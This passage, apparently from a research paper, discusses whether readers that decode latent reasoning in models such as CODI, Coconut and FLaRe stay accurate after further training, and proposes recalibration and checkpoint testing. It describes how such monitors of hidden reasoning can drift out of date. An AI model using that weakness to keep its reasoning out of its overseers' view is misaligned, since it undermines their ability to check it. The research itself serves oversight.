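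Finally, readings have to stay valid when the model trains further. Wang and colleagues kept the CODI models fixed, so their results don't show how long a calibration lasts. It may not last, because further training made the answers of Coconut on ProsQA and of FLaRe depend less on their latent tokens. Natural language autoencoders still reconstruct hidden states well after light fine-tuning, but their descriptions may not stay accurate.

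Researchers could recalibrate CLR after each round of training. This would take little effort for final answers, because the model produces the labels whenever it finishes a problem. For silent steps, equivalent labels exist only in tasks with known intermediate results. On those tasks, researchers could keep training a latent reasoning model without updating its reader, and measure at each checkpoint how often the reader's sets still contain the right intermediate value.
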